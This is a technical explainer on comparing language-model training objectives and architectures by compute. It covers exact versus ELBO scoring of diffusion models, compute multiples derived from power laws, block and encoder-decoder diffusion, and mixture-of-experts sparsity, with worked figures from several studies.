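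### Whether the chosen order flatters the diffusion model

An autoregressive model has to work from left to right, while a diffusion model can start with the easy words. This would be an unfair advantage if researchers tried many orders on each text and kept the best score. The probabilities of all possible texts would then add up to more than 1, so the score would not be a likelihood. DUEL avoids this by choosing each position using only the tokens already revealed. It picks the position where the network's top guess has the highest probability, whether or not that guess is correct, and a confident wrong guess adds heavily to the loss.

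The exact loss was higher than the bound in three of the 28 masked diffusion runs at Wang and colleagues' four smaller budgets. With 336 million parameters and 6×10^18 FLOPs, for example, the exact loss was 3.622 nats and the bound was 3.616. This can happen because the ELBO bounds the loss under random order, and the loss under the confidence rule can be higher.

Turok and colleagues scored the diffusion models in the same left-to-right order as the autoregressive ones, which left them no freedom to choose easy words, and still found a much smaller gap than with the bound. This result is even harder to attribute to scoring that favors the diffusion models.

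Language models also choose correct answers more often with exact scores. A model can answer a multiple-choice question by choosing the option with the highest likelihood. On six multiple-choice tests, LLaDA, the 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, averaged 54.3% accuracy with the ELBO, 56.8% with the confidence rule and 58.5% with left-to-right order. If exact scoring simply made every text look more probable, the ranking of the options would not have improved.

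The objection is stronger when researchers can choose among several rules. For one block diffusion model with 110 million parameters, Turok and colleagues measured a perplexity (e raised to the power of the NLL) of 21.5 with left-to-right order, 22.0 with the confidence rule and 22.4 with a rule based on the margin between the two most likely tokens. The bound was 23.5. The difference between the best and worst rules is 0.04 nats, equivalent to about 20% of the compute on Wang and colleagues' masked diffusion frontier. Researchers should therefore fix the rule in advance or choose it using separate text.

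Exact scoring also makes diffusion look better than it is in practice, because these figures are for a model that reveals one token per pass. At that rate, it needs as many passes as an autoregressive model and loses its main advantage in speed. In the same block diffusion model, revealing two tokens per pass raised the perplexity to 32, four raised it to 58 and eight to 141, even with the best rule at each speed. Tokens revealed in the same pass are drawn independently, so they can contradict each other. The increase from one token to two is 0.41 nats, about as large as the gap between autoregressive and masked diffusion models at Wang and colleagues' largest budget. The multiple of 12.8 is a fair comparison of how well the two kinds of model can represent text, but it does not apply to a diffusion model running at high speed.

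### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Losses per token are comparable only if both models divide the text into the same tokens. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually produces fewer, longer tokens, and each is harder to predict. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes removes this effect:

bits per byte = (NLL per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Suppose one model has a loss of 2.84 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, while another has a loss of 3.10 nats per token and its tokens average 4.5 bytes. The first model's loss is 1.02 bits per byte and the second's is 0.99, so the second is slightly better despite its higher loss per token.

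If both objectives use the same tokenizer, the conversion multiplies every loss by the same constant, so the compute multiple doesn't change. If they use different tokenizers, the conversion makes the units comparable, but the tokenizer still affects how much text fits into a training passage and how much compute the output layer uses.

Converting losses to bits per byte also does not make them comparable if they measure different things. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* reports its results in bits per byte but notes that they are not directly comparable with autoregressive results, because its values mix the likelihood of whole texts with the likelihood of texts given some visible tokens.

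### How the validation text changes the result

The best model size depends partly on the text used to measure the loss. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOPs. They measured the loss on the correct answers to knowledge questions and coding tasks, rather than on one general validation set, and fitted separate isoFLOP curves for each. The best models for knowledge questions were larger and trained on less data than the best models for code.

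The training mixture could have caused this difference, since about 58% of it was text rich in facts and only 20% was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore trained more models at the smallest budget with different mixtures. Raising the share of code from 11% to more than 80% moved the optimum for code towards larger models. But when each skill had the same share of relevant data, knowledge still needed more parameters than code. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, so a model needs more capacity to store them.

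At the smallest compute budget, the best model size varied by more than 30% between validation sets, and at the three largest budgets it still varied by more than 10%. A 30% error in model size wastes only about 2% of the compute, but the choice of validation text has a greater effect on a comparison of objectives if the text favours one of them.

Evaluations by Turok and colleagues show that this can happen. They compared an autoregressive model with a masked diffusion model, each with 110 million parameters and trained on the same collection of web pages, OpenWebText. The table gives both models' perplexities on held-out text from OpenWebText and on five other datasets.

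| Text | Autoregressive, exact | Masked diffusion, bound | Masked diffusion, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 17.5 | 23.0 | 21.9 |
| Wikipedia articles | 25.3 | 33.2 | 31.0 |
| News | 52.1 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| Passages from novels (Lambada) | 52.1 | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Medical papers | 48.6 | 43.6 | 42.0 |
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 41.2 | 38.4 | 37.6 |

The autoregressive model is clearly better on text like its training data, but the diffusion model is better on novels and both kinds of research paper. On those three datasets, even the diffusion model's upper bound is below the autoregressive model's exact perplexity, so exact scoring doesn't explain the result. Repeated data may partly explain it. The models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens from a collection of only about 9 billion, and an autoregressive model may fit text more closely after processing it many times. In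 an isoFLOP comparison, the main validation set should come from the same source as the training data, with other texts as separate checks.

### Objectives without a shared likelihood

Some objectives do not give a likelihood for a whole sequence. Protein models provide an example, with each amino acid in the protein's chain treated as a token. Causal protein models predict the next amino acid, as autoregressive language models do with words. Masked protein models typically hide a fixed share of the amino acids, often 15%, and learn to restore them. Their loss is measured on mostly visible sequences and does not add up to a probability for the whole protein.

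In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (2024), Cheng, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 masked and causal models, with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters, on 939 million protein sequences. They fitted a separate scaling law for each objective. With ten times the compute, the best masked model is about six times as large and trains on 1.7 times as much data, while the best causal model is about four times as large and trains on about three times as much. These growth rates, unlike the losses, can be compared between the two objectives.

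To relate the objectives, the researchers trained models on the causal task and then on the masked task, and compared their final masked loss with that of models trained on the masked task from the start. They measured the value of the causal stage in effectively transferred tokens, the number of extra masked training tokens a model would need to reach the same loss without that stage.

This method does not need a shared likelihood, but its result depends on the task chosen for the second stage. Masked prediction is a natural measure of how useful causal training is to a masked model, but it would be a biased measure of which objective is better overall, because one of the two trains on it directly.

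### Likelihood, benchmarks and speed

A lower loss is useful only if it leads to better models. Wang and colleagues tested this on five types of model (autoregressive, masked diffusion and three kinds of block diffusion), using the best model of each type at each budget. They dropped three of their eleven benchmarks because the models stayed at chance on one, accuracy fell as compute rose on another, and the third had only 100 questions. They then ranked the model types by average accuracy on the other eight and by likelihood. The two rankings matched exactly at the three largest budgets. At 10^20 FLOPs, the autoregressive model averaged 44.5% accuracy and masked diffusion 40.9%.

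The match is looser across all ten model types. At 10^20 FLOPs, for example, the encoder-decoder model with blocks of eight tokens averaged 42.6%, and the version with blocks of four averaged 42.3% despite its better likelihood. Differences of a few tenths of a point are within the noise. The gap between models also varies widely by benchmark. The autoregressive model led masked diffusion by 6.7 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a description, but by only 1.2 on Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage. Lambada is also one of the datasets on which the smaller diffusion model had the better perplexity.

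*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* has the clearest case of a model with a worse likelihood doing better on a task. Its researchers trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens each. They then trained them further on 385,000 examples of school mathematics, tuned the learning rate for each model, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems:

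| Model | Correct answers on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Duo (uniform-state diffusion) | 65.8% |
| Autoregressive | 62.9% |
| Masked diffusion | 58.8% |
| Eso-LM (a hybrid of autoregression and masked diffusion) | 33.4% |

In the study's isoFLOP experiments, Duo needed about 23 times the autoregressive compute to reach the same loss, as measured by Duo's own bound. Duo's lead on GSM8K is about 38 questions out of 1,319. With only one trained model of each type, this lead is suggestive but not conclusive. The standard error of the difference is nearly two percentage points from the choice of questions alone, and another training run could shift the difference further. All four models also had the same size and number of training tokens, so the test does not compare each objective at its best allocation. The autoregressive model came first on all six benchmarks scored by likelihood, with 72.7% against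 Duo's 53.4% on a set of easy science questions.

All the models generated their GSM8K answers one token at a time from left to right, at about 25 tokens per second, so faster generation does not explain the GSM8K result. In a separate test, the researchers let the diffusion models produce several tokens at once and measured how quickly each type of model could reach a given text quality. The autoregressive model produced the best text and led at speeds below 200 tokens per second. Duo led from 200 to 400 and above 600, and Eso-LM led from 400 to 600. Eso-LM had the worst likelihood of the four models, but it can store and reuse earlier calculations, which the other two diffusion models cannot.

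These speed results rely on generative perplexity, which measures how predictable the generated text is to another language model, in this case Llama 2. Repetitive text is very predictable, so it can get a good (low) score. In Turok and colleagues' most extreme example, a sample that ended with the letter "I" repeated 264 times had a generative perplexity of 4.8, while a garbled but recognisable news report had 336. They also used another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to compare samples from different decoding rules. Among comparisons with a clear winner, generative perplexity matched Claude's choice in only one of seven for a small model, but in all seven for LLaDA. The perplexity from exact scoring matched it in all fourteen.

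The speed study measured the diversity of its samples, which was similar across models, though slightly lower for Duo. Extreme repetition is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. But generative perplexity can also be low for text that is smooth from word to word and incoherent overall, and a diversity check would not detect that.

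## Expressing the gap between two objectives as a compute multiple

At 10^20 FLOPs, Wang and colleagues' compute-optimal autoregressive and masked diffusion models differ by about 0.4 nats in exact loss. It is hard to tell from this difference alone how much less efficient the diffusion model is. The compute multiple expresses the gap as the compute that objective X needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute that a reference objective Y needs to reach the same loss.

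### Deriving the multiple from two power laws

Suppose the two frontiers are L_X = a_X·C^(−α_X) and L_Y = a_Y·C^(−α_Y), with both exponents taken as positive. Objective X trains with a budget C. The reference reaches the same loss at the budget C_Y for which

a_Y·C_Y^(−α_Y) = a_X·C^(−α_X)

Solving for C_Y gives

C_Y = (a_Y/a_X)^(1/α_Y) · C^(α_X/α_Y)

and dividing C by C_Y gives the multiple:

m(C) = (a_X/a_Y)^(1/α_Y) · C^(1 − α_X/α_Y)

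If the exponents are equal, C cancels, so the multiple is the same at every budget and the frontiers are parallel lines on logarithmic axes. If α_X is larger than α_Y, objective X improves faster and the multiple shrinks as compute grows, while a smaller α_X makes the multiple grow.

Wang and colleagues' fits for masked diffusion scored with the ELBO are a = 49.93 and α = 0.0623. Their autoregressive fits are 40.95 and 0.0618. At 10^20 FLOPs the two factors are:

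(49.93/40.95)^(1/0.0618) = 1.2193^16.18 = 24.7

(10^20)^(1 − 0.0623/0.0618) = (10^20)^(−0.0081) = 0.69

Their product is 17.0. The published multiple is 17.8 because Wang and colleagues start from the lowest loss at 10^20 FLOPs (about 2.841 nats) instead of the fitted law's 2.834. This loss difference of less than 0.3% changes the multiple by more than 4%. The exponent 1/α_Y is about 16, so any small percentage error in a loss becomes about 16 times as large in the multiple. By the same arithmetic, the range of published diffusion multiples, from 3 to 64, corresponds to a loss difference of only about 21%.

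With ELBO scoring, the two exponents are so close that a tenfold increase in compute lowers the multiple by only 2%. With exact scoring, the fitted coefficient and exponent for masked diffusion are 57.87 and 0.0659. The formula gives a multiple of 12.7 at 10^20 FLOPs, which falls by 14% with each tenfold increase in compute.

These trends depend on the form of the scaling law. If both frontiers have the same irreducible loss E, the derivation still works with L − E in place of L, but the fitted exponents change. For encoder-decoder block diffusion with blocks of 16 tokens, Wang and colleagues' exponent is 0.063 with E = 0 and 0.131 with E = 1.5 nats. The autoregressive exponents are 0.062 and 0.147. For the same runs, ten times the compute therefore appears to narrow the gap by about 6% if E = 0, but widen it by about 28% if E = 1.5 nats. Five compute budgets aren't enough to tell which fit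 is right.

### Reading the multiple inside or beyond the measured range

The formula takes a diffusion model and gives the smaller compute budget at which an autoregressive model matches it. With exact scoring, the masked diffusion model at 10^20 FLOPs matches an autoregressive model at about 7.8×10^18 FLOPs, which is within the range of autoregressive budgets that Wang and colleagues tested.

The other way is to take the autoregressive loss at 10^20 FLOPs and extend the diffusion frontier until it reaches that loss. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) obtained the figure of 16 this way. On Wang and colleagues' frontier, the diffusion model reaches that loss at about 10^21 FLOPs, ten times their largest diffusion budget.

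The two readings agree if the exponents are equal. If the gap is narrowing, the extrapolated reading is lower, because it describes the gap at a larger diffusion budget. In Wang and colleagues' study, the readings differ most for masked diffusion with exact scoring, where they are 12.8 and 10.5. For encoder-decoder block diffusion with blocks of 32, they are 7.8 and 7.4.

Extrapolation also magnifies the effect of errors in the slope. If each fitted line pivots around the middle of its data, an error of 0.002 in the diffusion exponent changes the extrapolated multiple by about 11%, while the same error in the autoregressive exponent changes the multiple within the data range by about 4%.

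The choice of formula matters even more. The table applies three forms of scaling law to the same compute-optimal losses from Wang and colleagues, all scored exactly:

| Form of the law | Inside the measured range | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Power law for the loss | 12.8 | 10.5 |
| Power law for perplexity | about 13 | about 7 |
| Power law for the loss, with a floor of 1.5 nats | about 13 | about 17 |

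The first column barely changes because all three curves pass close to the same autoregressive measurements. The curves separate beyond the data, so the extrapolated multiple varies by more than a factor of two. The multiple measured within the range of the data is the better one to report.

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* and *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* both use the second form, a power law for perplexity, which is common in this field. Under this form, loss falls by a fixed number of nats, rather than a fixed percentage, with every tenfold increase in compute. The two papers' exponents are therefore not comparable with Wang and colleagues', and frontiers that are parallel on one measure are not parallel on the other.

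Few budgets allow an in-range reading, because the two ranges of measured loss overlap so little. For full-sequence masked diffusion, only the reading at 10^20 FLOPs qualifies. Even there, the ELBO multiple of 17.8 corresponds to an autoregressive budget of 5.6×10^18 FLOPs, slightly below the smallest one tested. A single reading gives the size of the gap at one budget but can't show how the gap changes with compute.

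### Estimates for full-sequence diffusion

The oldest compute multiple still cited is 64, from the study that introduced Plaid, a diffusion model that adds continuous noise to the vectors representing tokens. The four later studies use the same dataset (SlimPajama), tokenizer, passage length (2,048 tokens) and range of compute budgets (6×10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs), so their results are unusually easy to compare.

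| Study | Model | Score | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Masked diffusion | Bound | 16 |
| *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Masked diffusion, 1/t weighting in training | Bound | 16 |
| | Masked diffusion, no weighting in training | Bound | 14 |
| | Uniform-state diffusion (Duo) | Bound | 23 |
| | Eso-LM | Bound | 32 |
| *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* | Masked diffusion, no weighting in training | Bound | 14 |
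| | Uniform-state diffusion (Duo) | Bound | 22 |
| | Continuous diffusion (RePlaid) | Bound | 20 |
| | The same, without self-conditioning | Bound | 27 |
| Wang and colleagues | Masked diffusion, no weighting in training | Bound | 17.8 |
| | The same models | Exact | 12.8 |

Nie and colleagues used the same Llama-style transformer for both objectives, except that the diffusion version had an extra mask token and let every position use the text on both sides. They set the length of each run using the compute estimate 6ND, where N excludes embedding parameters. This estimate undercounts the compute of the small autoregressive model and the larger diffusion model that matches it by similar factors, so a full count would probably change the multiple by no more than a tenth. Nie and colleagues found the two slopes similar enough to treat the gap as constant, and described it as relatively small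 compared with the factor of 64 reported for continuous diffusion.

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* used a different network, the diffusion transformer, which has extra parameters that encode how much noise its input contains. The autoregressive version kept these parameters but always received a noise level of zero. With the original weighted loss, masked diffusion again needed 16 times as much compute as the autoregressive model. Dropping the 1/t weighting from training, but not from scoring, reduced this to 14 times. Eso-LM had the largest gap, at 32 times. In the version tested, each token can use only the tokens that precede it in a random order, so the model has less context for each prediction.

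In the third study, Yang, Guo and colleagues rebuilt Plaid with the same network as the models it was compared with and called the result RePlaid. The multiple fell from 64 to 20. Part of that improvement relies on self-conditioning, in which the model's first prediction of the text is fed back in as an additional input. Without self-conditioning, the multiple was 27. They used it on a quarter of the training examples, which raised the compute per step by about 8%, and shortened the runs to compensate. Because so much changed between the two studies, the earlier figure of 64 can't be taken as a property of continuous diffusion.

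Yang and colleagues also reran the masked and uniform-state models, using a peak learning rate of 2×10^−4 where the earlier paper lists 4×10^−4, and got compute multiples of 14 and 22, almost the same as before. The results are therefore repeatable, although the two studies share three researchers and much of their method.

The remaining disagreement over masked diffusion's compute multiple, 14 versus 17.8, corresponds to a difference of only about 1.5% in loss. Wang and colleagues point to the different network as an explanation, but the perplexity fit could also account for some of it. The ranking of masked, uniform-state and continuous diffusion is less certain than it appears from the individual numbers, because it compares different bounds.

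All these multiples compare models at their compute-optimal sizes. The comparison between RePlaid and masked diffusion changes when a developer trains a small model well past its optimal compute. At a given size, RePlaid trained with 3.1 times its optimal compute has the same loss as masked diffusion trained with 6.9 times its optimal compute. With further training, RePlaid has the lower loss, even though its compute multiple is worse.

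### Block diffusion and the encoder-decoder design

Exact scoring alone brought Wang and colleagues' multiple down to 12.8. Their other reductions come from changing the model itself.

Block diffusion works through equal-length blocks of text from left to right. Within a block, the model restores hidden tokens in any order. Each prediction is easier on average because the model always has the complete text of the earlier blocks as context.

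Training takes more compute, however, because the network processes two copies of the passage, one complete and one partly masked, to learn from every block in one pass. By Wang and colleagues' formulas, a model with 170 million parameters and blocks of 32 uses about 2.5 billion FLOPs per token of text, compared with 1.5 billion for full-sequence masked diffusion. With the same compute, it therefore trains on much less text. It still reaches a lower loss, and the multiple falls from 12.8 to 9.6.

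The encoder-decoder design removes most of the duplicated work. Some of the layers form an encoder that processes the complete text, and the others form a decoder that uses the encoder's output to fill in the masked block. Each copy of the passage therefore goes through only part of the network, which brings compute back to about 1.5 billion FLOPs per token and the multiple down to 7.8.

| Block size | Block diffusion | Encoder-decoder block diffusion | Compute saved by the encoder-decoder |
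|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 19% |
| 16 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 19% |
| 8 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 22% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 27% |

The encoder-decoder models had an advantage in this comparison because, at every size and budget, Wang and colleagues kept only the split of layers between encoder and decoder that gave the lowest validation loss. Choosing the best of about ten noisy results could lower the loss by roughly 0.01 nats by chance, equivalent to about 6% of the compute, which is too little to explain a saving of 19% to 27%.

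Later users can skip most of that search. The best share of layers for the decoder depended almost entirely on the block size b:

decoder share ≈ 0.556 + 0.043·log2 b

This puts 77% of the layers in the decoder for blocks of 32 and 64% for blocks of 4. In 84% of the 142 combinations of size, budget and block length, the rule came within 0.005 nats of the best division found.

### How autoregressive a small block is

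On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the reduction from 17.8 to 3.0 comes from shrinking the blocks from 32 tokens to 4, the change that makes the model most like an autoregressive one. Exact scoring contributes about 19%, the move to blocks of 32 about 16%, and the encoder-decoder about 12%.

A block of one token makes the resemblance complete. The model always has to predict that single hidden token from all the text before it, which is exactly the autoregressive task. With larger blocks, it has to predict each token from the earlier blocks plus any subset of the other tokens in the same block:

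| Block size | Possible sets of visible tokens within the block, for each prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 (autoregressive) | 1 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 128 |
| 16 | 32,768 |
| 32 | about 2.1 billion |

Going from 32 to 4 removes nearly all of the extra prediction problems that distinguish masked diffusion from autoregressive training, so one would expect a smaller multiple. Wang and colleagues take the gain from block diffusion as evidence that some left-to-right structure helps a model learn language.

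The multiple also reflects compute unrelated to the objective. Ordinary block diffusion with one-token blocks would have the same task as an autoregressive model, but would process the passage twice and need nearly twice the compute. This duplication could therefore account for about half of the 4.1 multiple at block size 4. The encoder-decoder saving is the clearest efficiency improvement because it keeps the same blocks, and so the same amount of left-to-right structure.

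A model with blocks of 4 still differs from an autoregressive model because it can generate up to four tokens in one pass, and the developers of two families of large diffusion models, SDAR and FLARE, chose that block size for training. But it gives up much of the parallelism that makes diffusion attractive. Wang and colleagues treat blocks of 8 to 32 tokens as the practical range because they make good use of GPUs. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has to perform about 300 operations for every byte it reads from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy. A server gets close to that level with blocks of 32 tokens when it handles 8 texts at once, or blocks of 8 when it handles 32, and smaller blocks leave more of the chip idle.

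The compute multiple for a given block size corresponds to a maximum number of tokens that the model can reveal per pass. The multiple is 7.8 for up to 32 tokens per pass and 3.0 for up to 4. Neither figure includes the loss of quality from revealing several tokens at once.

### How the best model size grows

Published estimates of the gap vary less than estimates of the best size for a masked diffusion model. Nie and colleagues found that the best masked diffusion model was about half the size of the best autoregressive model at every budget they tested. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* obtained N ≈ 0.0216·C^0.514 from nine budgets between 3×10^18 and 10^21 FLOPs. Because this exponent is close to 0.5, the best diffusion model grows with compute at about the same rate as an autoregressive model under the Chinchilla rule. It is smaller, however, and trains on two to five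 times as much data. Von Rütte and colleagues found a larger exponent of 0.566 for masked diffusion.

Wang and colleagues' runs point to faster growth. Fitting parabolas to their exactly scored masked diffusion models gives these best sizes, shown beside the autoregressive sizes from the worked example:

| Budget (FLOPs) | Masked diffusion | Autoregressive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×10^18 | 67 million | 179 million | 0.38 |
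| 10^19 | 100 million | 257 million | 0.39 |
| 3×10^19 | 281 million | 561 million | 0.50 |
| 6×10^19 | 405 million | 788 million | 0.51 |

In the parabolas, the diffusion optimum stays at 40% to 50% of the autoregressive one, in line with Nie and colleagues. It does not overtake the autoregressive optimum at 6×10^19 FLOPs, although the best single runs had suggested that it does. The size exponent from these four budgets is 0.81, with a 95% interval from about 0.57 to 1.05, which excludes 0.514 and narrowly excludes 0.566.

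Several differences in method could explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues' parameter count and fixed training settings both raise the exponent, while von Rütte and colleagues left the output layer out of their compute count. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* bases its law on the simple 6ND count and uses the smoothed training loss, whereas Wang and colleagues measured loss on a separate validation set.

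Noise is another cause, because masked diffusion curves are rougher than autoregressive ones. At 10^19 FLOPs, for example, the exact loss rises from 3.208 nats at 142 million parameters to 3.318 at 231 million and 3.374 at 336 million, then falls to 3.351 at 472 million. A few irregular points like these can move the minimum of a fitted parabola a long way.

The minimum may also become harder to locate as budgets grow. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues, 2026) reports that isoFLOP curves flattened as compute increased, and the range of model sizes with nearly the lowest loss widened by about two orders of magnitude. The study used continuous diffusion models trained on speech, so the result may not carry over to masked diffusion models trained on text. In Wang and colleagues' masked diffusion runs, the curvature of the fitted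 parabola falls from 0.58 at the smallest budget to 0.37 at 6×10^19 FLOPs, but not steadily.

For choosing the model size of a large run, the exponents of 0.514 and 0.566 are safer. The first comes from budgets spanning a factor of more than 300, and the second from a study that tuned its training settings. If the two rules agree at 10^20 FLOPs, their model sizes differ by a factor of only 1.4 at 10^23, which would waste about 5% of the compute if the IsoFLOP curves are as steep as those measured so far. An exponent of 0.81 would give a model more than seven times as large as the 0.514 rule does at 10^23. Errors in the exponent affect the compute multiple much less.

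### Fitting the ratio of two losses

Fitting two frontiers separately and then comparing them is a roundabout way to find out whether a gap is closing. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, fit the ratio of the two losses directly:

G(C) = L_X(C)/L_Y(C) = γ·C^Δ

γ is a_X/a_Y and Δ is α_Y − α_X. X is catching up if Δ is negative and falling behind if it is positive. Held and colleagues designed this analysis to track gaps between test sets, such as science and humanities questions, but they also applied it to training methods. Both training methods must be scored on the same text with the same measure, which for diffusion means exact scoring wherever possible.

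The ratio is closely related to the compute multiple:

m(C) = G(C)^(1/α_Y)

At 10^20 FLOPs, the fitted masked diffusion loss is 1.170 times the autoregressive loss. Raising this ratio to the power 16.18 gives a compute multiple of 12.7, so a fairly small gap in loss corresponds to a large gap in compute.

If both objectives use the same budgets, an ordinary least-squares fit to the logarithm of the ratio gives the same Δ as subtracting the two separate exponents, but with a better estimate of the error. Wang and colleagues' two frontiers bend slightly in the same direction, and most of that bend cancels in the ratio. For masked diffusion with exact scoring, Δ is about −0.0041. The scatter of the five ratios gives a standard error of about 0.0014, compared with about 0.002 if the two fits are treated as independent.

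With only three degrees of freedom, the 95% interval still just includes zero. Held and colleagues recommend interpreting a trend's direction only if it is significant at the 5% level in a bootstrap test. By that standard, the apparent narrowing of the diffusion gap is at most suggestive.

The ratio of two losses can also mislead when both approach the same irreducible value, because it then approaches 1 whatever happens to the compute multiple. Suppose both objectives have a floor of 1.5 nats, and X always needs ten times the compute of Y. The ratio of their losses would still shrink as budgets grew, and a relative scaling law would show X catching up even though the multiple stayed at ten. A falling ratio is therefore weaker evidence that the compute gap is closing than it appears, especially at large budgets.

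The method is most useful when frontiers nearly coincide on an ordinary plot, as they do in Held and colleagues' comparison of optimisers. They trained Llama-style models with AdamW, three variants of it and a newer optimiser called Muon. The losses differ by only a percent or so, but on a frontier like Wang and colleagues' autoregressive one, even a 1% difference in loss is equivalent to about 17% of the compute. Plotting the results as ratios to AdamW makes the trends easy to see. Muon had the largest advantage at small budgets but lost much of it as compute grew, while the variants designed for more stable training gained steadily. A shared floor would shrink every optimiser's percentage advantage, so it might explain some of Muon's decline, but not why those variants improved.

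## Comparing architectures with the same method

Two architectures trained to predict the next token are easier to compare than an autoregressive model and a diffusion model. Both give an exact NLL on the same text, so researchers need no bound and no rule for choosing the order of tokens. Model size is harder to handle. In a dense transformer, every parameter is used for every token, so the number of parameters largely determines the compute per token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The compute for attention depends on the length of the passage as well as the size of the network, and a recurrent model has no attention.

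A comparison at equal size therefore depends on which parameters one counts. An isoFLOP comparison avoids this problem, because the efficiency frontier relates loss to compute alone.

### Total and active parameters

Most of the parameters in a transformer layer are in its feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has several such blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to one or a few of them. The total parameters include every expert, while the active parameters are those a given token uses. Training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens.

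*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines sparsity as the share of experts that a token does not use, so one active expert out of eight gives a sparsity of 87.5%. In the paper's standard design, a layer of width d has 4d² attention parameters and 12d² parameters in each expert. With one of eight experts active, the layer has 100d² total parameters and 16d² active parameters, a ratio of 6.25. With one of 32 experts active, the ratio is 24.25.

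The loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues shows why sparse models should train on more tokens per active parameter. Let g be the ratio of total to active parameters, and suppose that idle parameters are as useful as active ones. The loss is then

L = E + A/(g·N_active)^α + B/D^β

A larger g reduces the part of the loss due to limited model size but not the part due to limited data, so the optimum shifts towards fewer active parameters and more tokens. If α equals β, the optimal number of tokens per active parameter rises by a factor of g, and the dense model needs g times the compute to reach the same loss. In practice, an idle parameter lowers the loss less than an active one, so both effects are smaller.

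### The compute multiple of a sparse model

Abnar and colleagues trained models at five compute budgets from 3×10^19 to 10^21 FLOPs and seven sparsity levels from 0 to 98%. At each budget, they fitted a quadratic surface to the loss as a function of total parameters and sparsity, then checked it against a separate parabola for each sparsity level. At every budget, the lowest loss fell as sparsity increased, and the model that reached it had more total parameters but fewer active ones.

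One commentator read their plots as showing a compute multiple of about 3 for one active expert in eight and 6 for one in 32, with three and six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. The paper's fitted formula gives a way to check this:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ·N^γ) + e

N is the total number of parameters and S is the sparsity. The fitted exponents are α = 0.5962, β = 0.3954, γ = 0.1595, δ = 0.1603 and λ = −0.1666, and the other constants are a = 16,612.5, b = 5,455.67, c = 0.4598, d = 17.26 and e = 0.94. Setting D to C/(6·N_active), using the ratios of 6.25 and 24.25, and searching for the lowest loss at 10^20 FLOPs gives:

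| | Dense | 1 expert in 8 | 1 expert in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 640 million | 450 million | 390 million |
| Total parameters | 640 million | 2.8 billion | 9.4 billion |
| Tokens | 26 billion | 37 billion | 43 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 41 | 83 | 112 |
| Loss (nats) | 2.589 | 2.415 | 2.330 |
| Dense compute for the same loss | 1.0 times | 3.2 times | 6.3 times |

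The calculation leaves out embeddings and the compute used by attention. It supports the commentator's two compute multiples. Both are within the measured range, since the matching dense models would use 3.2×10^20 and 6.3×10^20 FLOPs. The calculation does not support the token figures, because tokens per active parameter rise by factors of 2.0 and 2.7, not 3 and 6.

The two readings disagree less than their token ratios suggest, because at a fixed budget the ratio of tokens to parameters is inversely proportional to the square of model size. Their best sizes differ by factors of only about 1.2 and 1.5, which are hard to measure on a flat isoFLOP curve. By the same formula, giving the sparse models the dense model's active size and token count would waste only about 4% of their compute with eight experts and 8% with 32.

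Keeping the token count fixed while models grow is a more serious mistake, because it moves the runs further and further from the optimum. Abnar and colleagues describe a dispute that arose partly from this mistake. Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that experts helped less as the underlying model grew. Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) attributed the shrinking benefit partly to keeping the number of training tokens and the size of the experts fixed. When they varied both, sparse models could beat dense ones at any budget.

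The multiple for 32 experts is the less certain of the two. The model with 32 experts has 97% sparsity, while the sparsest models used to fit the formula had 95%. On models with 98% sparsity, the formula explained only 68% of the variance in loss. Even on the runs used to fit it, the formula was typically off by about 0.024 nats, equivalent to roughly 15% of the compute at this budget. The sparse models may also have had a slight advantage because they had extra settings to tune, including the size of the experts and the strength of the penalty that spreads tokens evenly among them.

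### Whether the advantage of sparsity grows

Abnar and colleagues found that increasing sparsity lowered the loss at about the same rate at every compute budget. Because the frontier flattens as budgets grow, the same reduction in nats corresponds to a larger compute multiple at larger budgets. In their formula, the multiple for a model with one in eight experts active rises from 3.1 when the sparse model is trained with 3×10^19 FLOPs to 3.5 when it is trained with 2.9×10^20.

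According to the formula, this advantage continues indefinitely, because λ is negative and greater sparsity therefore lowers the loss by an amount that no increase in size or data can make up. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted an extended version of the formula to their own runs, with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters, and got a λ of +0.125. A positive λ means that sparsity raises the floor on the loss, so the advantage must eventually shrink. They measure sparsity as the share of idle parameters rather than idle experts, but that does not explain the change of sign. They also list λ among the constants that their data cannot determine separately. The trend at large budgets therefore remains open, although both groups found that sparser models perform better within the range they measured.

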